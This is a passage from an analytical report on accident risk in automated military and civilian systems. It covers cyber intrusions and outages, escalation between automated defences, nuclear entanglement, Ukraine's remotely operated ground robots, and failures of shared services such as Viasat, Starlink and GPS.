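Intrusions were speeding up before the newest models. CrowdStrike's annual *Global Threat Report* tracks how long criminals take to move from the first computer they enter to another on the same network. The average fell by more than half in two years, from 62 minutes in 2023 to 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions and can measure only those it sees.

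If an analyst needs 10 minutes to notice an intrusion, 15 to decide and 5 to isolate the computer, the response takes 30 minutes. That would have been 18 minutes faster than the average intruder in 2024, but a minute slower than the average in 2025. Only an automatic response would have had any chance against the fastest intruder.

AI also finds flaws for defenders to fix. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that AI recently helped uncover serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. The startup Calif said it had used AI to help find a bug in Java, another common language, and US authorities urged organisations on 17 November to install the fix.

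Each fix puts system owners under time pressure, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. Google reported in November that attackers were using AI agents to do this. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is still better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. Owners risk a break-in while they test a fix, but installing it at once risks an outage. Hurrying removes their margin for error, as it did for the captain of the *Torrey Canyon*.

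A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to this problem. Grantham-Philips and colleagues give the following explanations from those involved.

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Explanation given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 November | Microsoft | email and other workplace tools failed worldwide | a server upgrade failed, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer |
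| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | flights stopped nationwide for more than four hours | a network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | payments were late | a software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | its music service and app store went down | an internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | a classified internal network went offline | routine maintenance |

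United Airlines and Marriott also had technical problems. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The Associated Press did not independently verify these statements. It also reported a separate cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system.

Only the NSA's outage has been publicly linked to hurried patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, did not restart as expected after organisations installed the PHP fixes. The evidence that AI-driven patching caused the whole series is therefore thin. The explanations suggest a simpler pattern, in which at least three of the five organisations broke their own systems while changing or maintaining them. Microsoft's case also shows that staged release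 can miss a defect, because the fault went unnoticed for months after installation began.

### How a fast exchange could escalate

Some scholars fear that automated attack and defence could draw two states into a conflict that neither chose. Suppose a program protecting one country's military network detects an intrusion from a server in a rival country and, as it is permitted to do, disables the server. Criminals had taken over that server, which also handles railway payments. The rival's software detects an attack on the railways and disables a system in the first country in return. Within minutes both governments face outages, and each has evidence that the other caused them.

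As in Scharre's comparison with the flash crash of 2010, nobody could have tested the two programs together, and no regulator could halt them. The likelihood of such an exchange depends on whether states let software strike outside their own networks without approval, and they have good reason to keep that secret.

The most serious failures of this kind would involve nuclear weapons. Schneider's (2026) literature review, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, distinguishes several ways cyber operations might lead to their use. A government might strike deliberately because it fears losing control of its weapons. It might misread an attack on conventional forces as the start of an attack on its nuclear ones. Or a weapon might go off without any decision to use it. On that last danger, Schneider quotes the political scientist Stephen Cimbala, who warned in 1999 that tight links between sensors,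 assessment centres and response systems made normal accidents more likely.

Schneider argues that the shape of a network affects which danger is greatest. If a few central hubs handle all the information, an attacker can be fairly sure of crippling the network, which makes a deliberate first strike more tempting. A network with many small nodes and alternative routes survives the loss of some of them, but it can be harder for its owners to understand. If it also serves conventional forces, Schneider expects a higher risk of accidents. Perrow likewise worried that backups could make a system harder to understand and more prone to accidents.

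### Reasons to expect restraint

Several findings count against rapid escalation. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, whose work Schneider summarises, argue that cyber weapons are awkward tools for coercion because they are hard to create and maintain. A major operation may take months to prepare for one target, and the target's owner can ruin it by updating the software. This makes a long exchange of improvised attacks between states less plausible.

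However, an attack that took months to prepare can still unfold in minutes. If the next software update could remove a government's access to a target, the government may also feel pressure to use that access during a crisis. AI agents could shorten the preparation, although a weapon for an unusual military system would still require information about that system.

Another reply is that many effects are temporary. A government that expects its railways to run again next week has less reason to answer with missiles. Maersk's recovery supports this, but Heritage Valley went without some of its systems for a month, which can be a long time for people who need care. Repair also requires the attacks to stop, and in a continuing exchange they might not.

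States have so far tended to respond to cyber operations with restraint. Schneider reports that studies of large sets of past cyber incidents, cyber operations within wars, wargames and survey experiments all found no link between cyber operations and more violent crises. NotPetya, for example, did billions of dollars of damage in NATO countries, and the public response was mainly blame, sanctions and indictments.

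In a survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Schneider gave Americans different versions of a fictional attack, with comparable harm done by different means, and asked how their country should respond. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force when the means was a cyberattack, which suggests that people react to more than the amount of damage. Kreps and Schneider think cyberattacks may provoke weaker emotions than other uses of force. Survey answers are a limited guide to what leaders would do, though leaders do have to consider public anger.

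The most detailed evidence on nuclear crises comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), a study of a wargame that 580 people played in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a territorial dispute. The researchers randomly chose whether to tell each team that it had a cyber weapon likely to cut off the rival's ability to launch nuclear attacks, that the rival had such a weapon against it, both, or neither. Every team then planned a response to a limited crisis, and most also planned one for an invasion in which the rival was considering using nuclear weapons first.

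| | Weapon only | Weapon and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear alert in the limited crisis | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Nuclear use in the limited crisis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nuclear use after the invasion | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

There was no evidence that a vulnerable state would strike first for fear of losing control of its weapons. In the vulnerability-only group, 60% of players in the limited crisis and 48% after the invasion thought the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own missiles would work. Teams with a cyber weapon and no vulnerability were more confident and more dangerous. Of these teams, 45% used the cyber weapon in the limited crisis and 82% used it after the invasion, often as part of a wider effort to destroy the rival's nuclear forces.

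Each group had only about 29 teams, so 21% is roughly six teams and 11% is roughly three. If cyber weapons made no difference, the chance that all nine teams would come from the groups that had one would be about 1 in 700. That result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference between six and three could easily be. The players were not heads of government, though many were senior professionals, and the researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be.

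The game also cannot show whether a machine-speed exchange would escalate, because the teams made only one plan for each crisis and had no live opponent to respond to it. The players showed restraint, but they had about three hours for the two crises together, which gave them time to think and argue.

Some teams planned to remove that time themselves. To protect their ability to retaliate, they would automate nuclear launches or let lower-ranking commanders order them. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Under that order, a commander who mistook a failed update for an attack could start a nuclear war.

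## Ground robots in Ukraine: machines that can stop

Unlike a computer network under attack, which has no state that is safe against every error, a ground robot carrying water to a trench seems to have an obvious safe state, because it can stop. It also moves no faster than a cyclist. Ukraine's army now uses enough ground robots to test whether low speed and the ability to stop are enough to keep coupling loose. If so, these robots should be the safest machines to leave unsupervised. Stopping does prevent most driving accidents there, but a robot that stops in view of the enemy may soon be destroyed, and one carrying a wounded soldier cannot wait.

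### What the robots do

Ukrainian forces completed 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry figures in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). That is one every 85 seconds on average, about as often as Starlink satellites manoeuvre to avoid other objects. But a robot's mission can last for hours, and a person steers the robot for most of that time.

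Most missions are supply runs. Robots also fetch the wounded, lay and clear mines, scout, launch aerial drones, and attack. The army relies on them because small explosive drones, which pilots steer by video, have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that about 95% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 300 tons in a month in early 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier.

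The mission count leaves out failures. For each successful mission they log, units earn points they can exchange for equipment. This gives them a reason to overreport successes, although the system is supposed to verify each claim.

Losses are harder to estimate. The head of the manufacturer Tencore said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. That rate cannot be typical, because if each of the 230 units that had ground robots by May 2026 lost two a day, Ukraine would lose about 14,000 a month, and it planned to contract only 25,000 for the first half of the year.

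Figures for Russian losses also conflict. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports that Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, yet its General Staff counts only 3,213 since 2022. Perhaps the larger figure includes robots that Russia could repair.

### Mostly remote control

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes most of these machines as remotely operated vehicles that need a constant control link. Their autonomy is usually limited to single tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator. Bidochko adds that most systems called autonomous follow a preset path or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. She also cites the head of Ark Robotics, who estimates that no more than 1% of systems used in combat are truly autonomous. The estimate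 comes from one manufacturer and is not limited to ground robots, but it fits the other accounts.

The war in Ukraine provides good evidence about what happens when a ground robot loses its operator, but much less about how ground robots behave when they are designed to work without one.

### Ground that slows robots and blocks signals

Ground robots typically drive at up to 15 kilometres an hour, but the terrain often keeps them far below that. In March 2026 a robot near Pokrovsk took more than 12 hours to drive 12 kilometres, pick up a casualty and drive the same distance back. It averaged under two kilometres an hour, less than half walking pace. During the trip a drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the casualty survived.

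On a slope, cutting the motors stops a robot only if its brakes hold. Craters, clay and undergrowth stop wheeled and tracked robots that would cope with a test range. A company commander near Kharkiv told CEPA, a think tank in Washington, that the company's robots also get caught in debris and the wires of abandoned power lines.

Operators may not see such hazards coming, because the cameras sit close to the ground and give a poor sense of depth. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that in Afghanistan in 2013 he spent nearly 40 minutes edging a bomb-disposal robot down a shallow ravine. None of its four cameras clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres and pieced the scene together from the separate views. The robot's ability to stop partly made up for his poor view.

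Terrain also cuts radio links. On perfectly flat ground, the line of sight between two antennas is roughly:

> distance in km ≈ 3.6 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

The heights h₁ and h₂ are in metres. A one-metre antenna on a robot and a three-metre mast give a distance of about ten kilometres, and any ridge or line of trees between them shortens it. With a relay aircraft at 100 metres, the distance rises to about 40 kilometres. In practice, the Kharkiv unit gets a range of about seven kilometres without an aircraft and 30 with one.

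Jamming gets worse as a robot approaches the enemy. Radio signals weaken with at least the square of distance, so if a robot is 15 kilometres from its operator and 3 kilometres from an equally powerful jammer, the jammer's signal is about 25 times stronger over open ground. Rivero notes that Ukraine's own jammers also cut its robots' links, an unintended interaction between friendly systems.

Satellite links avoid the problem of distance but are vulnerable to jamming. A Starlink terminal needs GPS to locate itself, so heavy GPS jamming can disable a robot's navigation and control link together, a common-mode failure. Since mid-2026 Russia has also jammed the frequencies the terminals use.

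The Kharkiv commander once helped guide a robot carrying a casualty over 1.7 kilometres while its Starlink connection dropped every five metres or so. The trip took two and a half hours. It would have taken ten minutes at ten kilometres an hour. The robot must have lost contact about 340 times and waited about 25 seconds each time. The commander thought 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

Russia had run into similar trouble with the Uran-9, a tracked robot with a cannon and anti-tank missiles that it tested in Syria. According to press accounts of a 2018 conference, a researcher from a Russian defence ministry institute said that operators could control it at only 300 to 500 metres in built-up areas, not the several kilometres they had expected. They lost control for up to a minute on 17 occasions and for up to an hour and a half on two. We can infer little about today's machines from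 these trials, except that heavy armament does not improve a weak control link. The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, reports that later robots such as the Kuryer drew on experience from Syria. By May 2026 analysts had recorded at least 20 types of Russian ground robot in combat, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet.

### The window at ten kilometres an hour

Suppose a supply robot is driving at ten kilometres an hour, or 2.8 metres a second, towards a shell crater 25 metres ahead. The table gives invented but plausible delays, first with live video, then with a 20-second break in the link while the robot keeps driving.

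| | Live video | Link lost for 20 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to effect | 9 s | 9 s |
| Time to notice | 2 s | 2 s |
| Message delay | 0.5 s | 20.5 s |
| Time for a command to act | 1 s | 1 s |
| **Window** | **5.5 s** | **−14.5 s** |

An attentive driver can manage with 5.5 seconds to decide. Halving the speed to five kilometres an hour would more than double that time, to 14.5 seconds, because the delays stay the same. Slowing down helps a great deal here, though it barely helped the machine with contact every six hours.

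If the robot keeps driving after it loses the link, it reaches the crater 11 seconds before the picture returns. But if it brakes after one second without a signal, it stops within about five metres, and the operator can take as long as needed to find a way round.

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says a robot that loses its control channel either stops or enters an uncontrolled state, according to Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware*. The timeout is also a compromise. On the Starlink trip described above, a one-second limit could have halted the robot hundreds of times. A three-second limit would prevent many needless stops but let the robot travel about ten metres blind, far enough to reach a ditch or a person.

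### When a halt is safe

Whether the halted robot is then safe depends on what it is carrying and who can see it.

| Task | What a halt does |
| --- | --- |
| Carrying supplies | delays the delivery and exposes the robot |
| Carrying a casualty | delays treatment and exposes the person |
| Laying mines | leaves a gap in the minefield and live mines on board |
| Guarding a position | lets the enemy through if the gun stops too |
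| Carrying explosives to a target | leaves a bomb wherever the robot stopped |

*Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russian drones and artillery are attacking evacuation robots. The same machine can therefore be safe to stop on the way out, when it is empty, but not on the way back with a wounded soldier.

Even for an empty robot, stopping replaces one danger with another. Suppose drones hit a robot in the open once every five hours on average. It would survive a 15-kilometre trip at 10 kilometres an hour about 74% of the time. An extra hour at a standstill would lower that to 61%. The enemy might also capture a halted robot and study its radio and software.

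A stranded robot can also get in the way of others. The Kharkiv unit had only two usable roads in its sector, and Russian drones patrolled both. When one of its robots broke down, weighing nearly 270 kilograms with its load, the crew fitted another with a hook and sent it out. The driver latched on after several attempts and towed the broken robot back. *A Ukrainian ground robot hauls up to 500 kg* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a new model that can tow broken robots.

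An improvised tow truck and a supply of spare robots are both the kind of buffer that Perrow associated with loose coupling. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, and Russian forces destroyed six robots on their way to fetch him before a seventh got him out. None of those losses caused another failure, but they delayed his rescue, and a more seriously wounded man might not have survived the delay.

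Soldiers can also accompany a robot that has lost its link. In March 2026 a Ukrainian battalion commander said that soldiers were accompanying many Russian robots. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink* attributes this to Russia's loss of satellite service. Accompanying the robots keeps them moving but exposes soldiers to the danger the robots were meant to spare them.

### Ways to keep a link

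Ukrainian units choose among several ways to keep control of their ground robots, based on distance, terrain and jamming. Each method gets around one obstacle by making the robot depend on something else.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What the robot then depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relay aircraft or relay robot | hills, trees and distance | a second machine staying in place |
| Fibre-optic cable | jamming | a single unbroken strand |
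| Satellite terminal | distance | open sky, GPS and a shared network |
| Several radio paths | failure of any one path | paths that do not fail together |
| Onboard navigation | loss of every link | an accurate map and position estimate |

A fibre-optic cable carries clear video that can't be jammed, but its length limits the robot's range, and shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. It also ties the robot to one path, since the cable lies along the route already travelled. Brave1, Ukraine's state defence-technology programme, said that when robots go back and forth along the same route, their cables can interfere with one another or with objects on the ground, according to Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025). Developers therefore intended cables mainly for one-way attacks. On a busy supply road, using cables to avoid jamming would couple otherwise independent robots.

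Having several radio paths loosens coupling most clearly, because the robot can use another path when one fails. One of the Kharkiv unit's robots has 16 connections and switches automatically to the best. How much this helps depends on whether the connections fail independently. If two links each fail 10% of the time, independently, both will be down 1% of the time. If half of each link's failures come from a shared cause, such as a jammer that covers both, both will be down just over 5% of the time.

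Satellite terminals give the whole fleet a shared cause of failure, as a worldwide Starlink outage in July 2025 showed. They can also be slow when the network is working. Rivero gives data rates as low as 10 megabits a second, and Bidochko says the uplink is often too slow for the continuous video that an armed robot needs.

Onboard navigation lets a robot travel without a link, but the operator can then no longer see what the robot sees. Suppose a robot without GPS estimates its position from its wheel rotations, with an error of 2% of the distance travelled. After five kilometres it could be 100 metres off, enough to miss the road. Cameras can correct the estimate by recognising landmarks, unless shelling has destroyed them. A robot that continues after losing contact operates much like an undersea vehicle, although it can still stop when its sensors disagree.

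Developers are working on robots that can continue or return without a link because stopping is worse for the mission. Supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the danger zone, and Bidochko lists this ability among the current priorities. Returning seems safer for a supply robot, since it has just covered the ground behind it. For a robot carrying explosives, neither continuing nor returning is obviously safe without someone watching.

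### Assaults and surrenders

Ukraine's Khartiia brigade carried out the country's first assault using only robots in late 2024. Others have followed, and some led to surrenders. A video from the summer of 2025, described by the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, shows several small robots approaching a Russian trench, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives. An aerial drone drops a bomb, one robot drives in and explodes, and the rest hold back. Someone in the trench then raises a piece of cardboard with an offer to surrender, and two soldiers walk out and are taken prisoner.

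The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that three soldiers surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026. It also cites the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that more than 100 Russian troops surrendered over the winter because of uncrewed systems, though that figure is not specific to ground robots.

Robots have also held ground. *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes one that defended an intersection with a heavy machine gun for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Drones overhead watched for movement and sent target data to its remote operator. UNITED24 Media reports that after a robots-only attack near Kupiansk, Khartiia stressed that dozens of planners, operators, mechanics and communications specialists had supported it. In Perrow's terms, these operations had many people available to notice and correct a fault.

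The largest reported assault is also the least certain. In early November 2026 Russian Telegram channels claimed that 28 armed robots had attacked near Lyman and that Russian troops had repelled them. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* cites no Ukrainian confirmation. The other cases come mostly from Ukrainian units, which have little reason to publish videos of their robots getting stuck.

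The cardboard sign is probably the best argument in these accounts for keeping an operator. Attacking someone who is clearly surrendering is unlawful, and a person watching a live picture can read a handwritten message. The robots that stayed back gave their operators time to read it. Software trained to find soldiers in trenches might have classified the two soldiers as targets, unless its developers had also prepared it to recognize improvised signs of surrender.

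### The most cluttered domain

Land is arguably not the safe domain, because a robot there has far more to hit than a vehicle in the sea or low orbit. Civilians, friendly troops, vehicles, animals and buildings can be within a few metres of it, and many of them move unpredictably. Interactions can therefore be complex even if each robot is slow and can halt.

The objection is strongest for armed robots, because their guns fire quickly even though the vehicles move slowly. A heavy machine gun fires about eight rounds a second, so if an operator took five seconds to notice a mistake and stop the gun, it would have fired about 40 rounds. Stopping the vehicle would not stop the gun, so an armed robot needs a separate safe stop for each, and stopping the gun may leave nearby soldiers undefended.

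Ukraine's experience probably understates this danger. Russian and Ukrainian drones can hit almost anything that moves near the front, so few people travel there in the open. The people closest to a robot are often soldiers who come out of a dugout to unload it. In a town full of residents, similar robots would encounter many more people by chance and have fewer places to stop without blocking an ambulance or someone's way out.

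Still, clutter does not automatically turn one failure into many, since a robot that hits a wall does not make the next robot hit one. Perrow's readers worry most about interactions that spread failures, and on land these tend to come through shared radio frequencies, roads or software.

### Larger fleets and automatic targeting

Manufacturers delivered about 15,000 ground robots to Ukrainian units in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before. Having more robots loosens coupling because a spare can replace one that fails, but only while something else can do the job if the whole fleet stops. In one Ukrainian regiment, robots now handle up to 90% of deliveries. A single robot that halts with a crate of ammunition causes little trouble. But if jamming halted all of them for a week, forward positions would depend on their stocks and on aerial drones, which carry much smaller loads, or soldiers would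 have to carry supplies on foot again.

More than 200 Ukrainian companies make ground robots, and the Kharkiv unit spends about a week adapting each new machine and writes its own software. This variety gives some protection, because a flaw in one unit's program would probably not stop its neighbours' robots. Bidochko sees more value in common standards and in Delta, the army's battle-management system, which plans and tracks air, sea and ground missions through one interface. She is surely right that shared standards make robots easier to repair and replace, but they also give more machines the same faults. An army would therefore be better off sharing spare parts and message formats more freely than control software.

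The need for operators also limits growth. Each additional robot generally needs another operator today, but armies want one person to supervise several. Jamming could then halt all of that person's robots at once, and the ones carrying casualties would need attention first.

Automatic targeting could change this assessment faster than growth in the number of robots alone. The robot that Ukraine landed on the Kinburn Spit from an uncrewed boat in July 2026 had a machine gun with AI-assisted targeting. The Ukrainian company DevDroid has added software that uses several cameras, including thermal ones, to help operators detect and identify people at longer range. This can give operators more time to decide, as long as they still check what the software detects. If the gun didn't need an operator's approval, it could keep working when the link fails, but nobody could then see a mistake.

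Some of this software comes in small modules that fit many machines, from explosive drones to turrets on ground robots, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A bad update to a popular module could affect weapons in the air and on the ground at once. The ground robots could stop and wait for a fix, but a drone already diving at a target could not.

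## How attacks in space and cyberspace tighten coupling elsewhere

Machines in all four domains use many of the same satellites, clocks, networks and programs. A fault in orbit or an intrusion into a company's network can therefore disable many robots and undersea vehicles at once, even if none of them was directly attacked. This can tighten coupling, because the machines fail together and commanders have less information and less time, but it can also loosen coupling if each unit falls back on its own local method.

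| Shared service | Undersea | Space | Cyber | Land |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite navigation | position fixes at the surface | positions of satellites in low orbit | clocks that keep networks in step | positions of robots and Starlink terminals |
| Satellite communications | orders and reports at the surface | commands relayed through other satellites | links to remote sites | video and control |
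| Common software | control stations ashore | ground stations | almost everything | control programs and targeting modules |

Governments chose some of this sharing. Brad Parkinson, the first chief architect of the Global Positioning System (GPS), told Congress in 1975 that civilians would also be able to use the military system, according to *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF). The foundation, which campaigns for a backup to GPS, credits civilian demand with shrinking receivers from racks of electronics to a chip costing a few dollars. Dyer (2026) told Congress that more than six billion devices now use GPS. An army that jams an enemy's GPS-guided drones will therefore usually also jam GPS on nearby ships, aircraft and phones.

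### Entanglement and nuclear warning

Strategists call two military functions entangled when they depend on the same systems, so that an attack on one affects both. In the best-known argument about entanglement, *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) warned that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly threaten command and warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

His main example is the American satellites that detect missile launches by their heat. They watch for a nuclear attack, but they also help the United States to intercept conventional missiles. In a conventional war, China or Russia would therefore have a good military reason to attack them. Even a limited attack could make it harder for Washington to see a nuclear strike coming, whatever the attacker intended. Acton describes three ways in which this could lead to nuclear war:

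- **Misinterpreted warning.** Officials take the attack on their satellites for the first step of a nuclear attack, since a state planning one would want to blind its victim first.
- **Damage-limitation window.** A state plans to survive a nuclear war by destroying or intercepting the enemy's missiles. It fears that it will soon have too few sensors left to do this, and acts while it still can.
- **Crisis instability.** A state fears losing its own nuclear forces, or control of them, and uses them early.

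Spying can cause the same trouble, because someone who finds a rival's program inside a warning network may be unable to tell whether it is meant to copy data or to shut the network down.

NORAD's staff could dismiss the false alarm from the faulty chip because satellites and radars had detected no launch. If an enemy had already disabled the satellites, the staff would have had the same few minutes to decide but one fewer independent check, and the loss of the satellites would itself have seemed like a reason to believe the alarm.

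In a 2021 Atlantic Council brief, Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa question whether weapons and systems with both nuclear and conventional roles make accidental nuclear war much more likely. States have operated such systems for decades without starting a nuclear war by accident. A leader who suspects an attack but is not sure also has a very strong reason to wait, because mistaken nuclear retaliation would provoke a nuclear attack.

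In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck two Russian early-warning radar sites, at Armavir and near Orsk, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that attacks on early-warning systems need not lead to nuclear escalation, but it is limited. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to read the strikes as preparation for a Ukrainian nuclear attack. A similar strike by the United States would have been much harder to interpret.

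Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer found no sign in their wargame that fear of losing control leads states to strike first, which is evidence against crisis instability. But they told vulnerable teams about the weapon that threatened them, so the game could not show what happens when officials see a failure and have to guess its cause.

Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov, in *Entanglement*, think politicians and military experts, including those in Russia, underestimate the danger because they firmly believe that escalation would be deliberate. If this is right, the lack of official worry offers little reassurance. Acton's (2018) policy brief recommends that governments start with steps they can take alone, such as making their own officials aware of the problem. Even this seemingly modest step matters, because a war planner who does not know that a satellite serves nuclear forces cannot weigh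 the risk of attacking it.

More satellites would help too, since losing two out of 200 blinds a country less than losing two out of six. The United States plans to spend about $33 billion over five years moving to large satellite networks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Calls for Coordinated Management of U.S. Military Space Supply Risks* (2026). However, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Defense Department had no coordinated way to manage the supply risks. Shortages had already delayed one missile-warning programme's first launch to May 2027. Satellites that share suppliers can also share defects, so 200 of them may not fail independently.

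### Viasat, February 2022

The attack on Viasat, an American company that sold internet access in Europe through the KA-SAT satellite, began on the morning Russia invaded Ukraine and required no weapon in space. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) traces the attack to a misconfigured device on the ground that gave staff remote access to the network. The attackers used this device to reach the part of the network that managed customers' modems, then sent the modems legitimate commands that overwrote essential data in their memory.

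| Time (UTC), 24 February 2022 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 03:02 | modems in Ukraine start flooding the network with traffic, which pushes others offline |
| next 73 minutes | staff try to force the hostile modems off, while others join in and the number online slowly falls |
| from about 04:15 | large numbers of modems across much of Europe drop out over about 45 minutes |
| within hours | the network is largely stable, but tens of thousands of modems do not come back |

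The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that officials later treated the attack as two separate incidents. The staff had more than an hour between the first sign of trouble and the mass loss of modems, but all they could see was a flood of traffic, and stopping it would not have saved the modems. Much like them, the operators at Three Mile Island had time to act but spent it on the wrong problem.

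A factory reset could restore a damaged modem, but Viasat often found it quicker to send a new one. By 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements, or about 880 a day, for modems that had mostly failed within an hour.

An intrusion on the ground disabled a satellite service without harming the satellite, and the outage disabled equipment on land in countries that were not at war. The Record puts the number of affected machines at 5,800. They were wind turbines, mostly in Germany, that their maker, Enercon, had monitored and controlled remotely through KA-SAT.

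The turbines kept generating electricity because their designers had given them an automatic mode that needed no link. Technicians could no longer monitor the turbines remotely and had to visit any that developed a fault. If each turbine needed attention once a month, technicians would have to make about 190 visits a day. The outage could have lasted some time before becoming dangerous, but the slack would have shrunk each day as unrepaired faults added up.

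Ukraine's losses are harder to judge. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, cites the Ukrainian official Victor Zhora, who spoke of a "huge loss in communications". Zhora later told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had misunderstood him, and that the armed forces mainly used landlines, with the modems as a backup. By his account, the attack destroyed a spare link while the main one kept working, so the armed forces had the kind of slack that Perrow describes in loosely coupled systems. A government at war has reasons to play down such a loss, so his later version isn't certain either.

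The attackers sent the commands that overwrote the modems through a channel that Viasat needed to maintain its network. Any army that wants to halt a whole fleet of robots with one order will need a similar channel. It would let the army respond much faster to a fault that affects the whole fleet, but it would also let an intruder stop every robot at once. An army could limit the damage by splitting the fleet into groups with separate credentials, though halting the whole fleet would then take longer.

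### Starlink, July 2025

On the evening of 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, although thousands of its satellites were still working. SpaceX vice-president Michael Nicolls blamed the "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network" (Protz, 2025, *Starlink back online overnight*).

Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 22:41 Kyiv time that Starlink was down along the entire front. Some units flew combat missions without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025). Others delayed missions, according to Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025). The units that waited loosened their coupling, while any that attacked without video removed a check. None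 of the accounts mentions an attack on the wrong target that night, but without video there might be no record of one.

Starlink failed again in September. *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations* cites Brovdi's report of a second failure along the whole front at 07:28, with service gradually returning by 08:02. It also describes disruptions in Europe, Asia and North America.

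With two outages totalling about three hours in a year, Starlink would still be available more than 99.96% of the time. Suppose that 100 units could instead use local radios, each of which fails independently 1% of the time. On average, one unit would be out of contact at any moment, about 30 times as many as with Starlink, but the chance that all 100 lost contact together would be practically zero. Any single commander would sensibly choose Starlink, but if they all did, the army would have a common-mode failure, because one outage could cut off every unit at once.

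The company that runs a shared service can also deny access to it. In September 2022, Ukrainian boats carrying explosives lost their Starlink connection as they approached the Russian fleet in Crimea, and they drifted ashore. Walter Isaacson first wrote that Elon Musk had ordered the service switched off, but later corrected this. Starlink had never been active that close to Crimea, and Musk had refused a request to activate it. The boats did no harm, but drifting is not a safe default if people might come across the explosives on shore.

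In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine restricted Starlink service in the country to registered terminals, mainly to cut off Russian units that were using smuggled ones. Soldiers then had to accompany many of Russia's ground robots, so one administrative change altered how an army used machines hundreds of kilometres apart. Ukraine now also depends on the register being accurate, because a mistake in it would disconnect a Ukrainian unit.

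### Jammed and faked navigation signals

A GPS signal reaches the ground at roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. With a clear line of sight, the signal from a one-watt jammer ten kilometres away would be more than 10,000 times as strong. Jamming drowns out the real signal, so a receiver can usually detect that it has lost its position. Spoofing replaces the real signal with a false one, and the receiver may keep reporting a precise but wrong position. A machine programmed to stop when it loses navigation is therefore protected against jamming but may keep driving when someone spoofs it.

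Researchers at Georgia Tech have identified 22 hot spots of interference at sea, according to RNTF. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, and analysts at the maritime data firm Windward blamed jamming. A ship's crew can check GPS against radar, depth and the view from the bridge, but an uncrewed vessel needs software to do this.

False signals have affected aircraft systems that seem to have little to do with navigation. A wrong position can trigger the terrain alarm's "pull up" warning while an aircraft is cruising at 11,000 metres. Pilots who learn to ignore the alarm or switch it off lose a safeguard for the rest of the flight. In 2024 the security researcher Ken Munro described an airliner whose clocks jumped forward by years during spoofing. It then lost its encrypted communications and was grounded for weeks. This is a clear example of interactive complexity,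 because few people would have expected a false position to have those effects.

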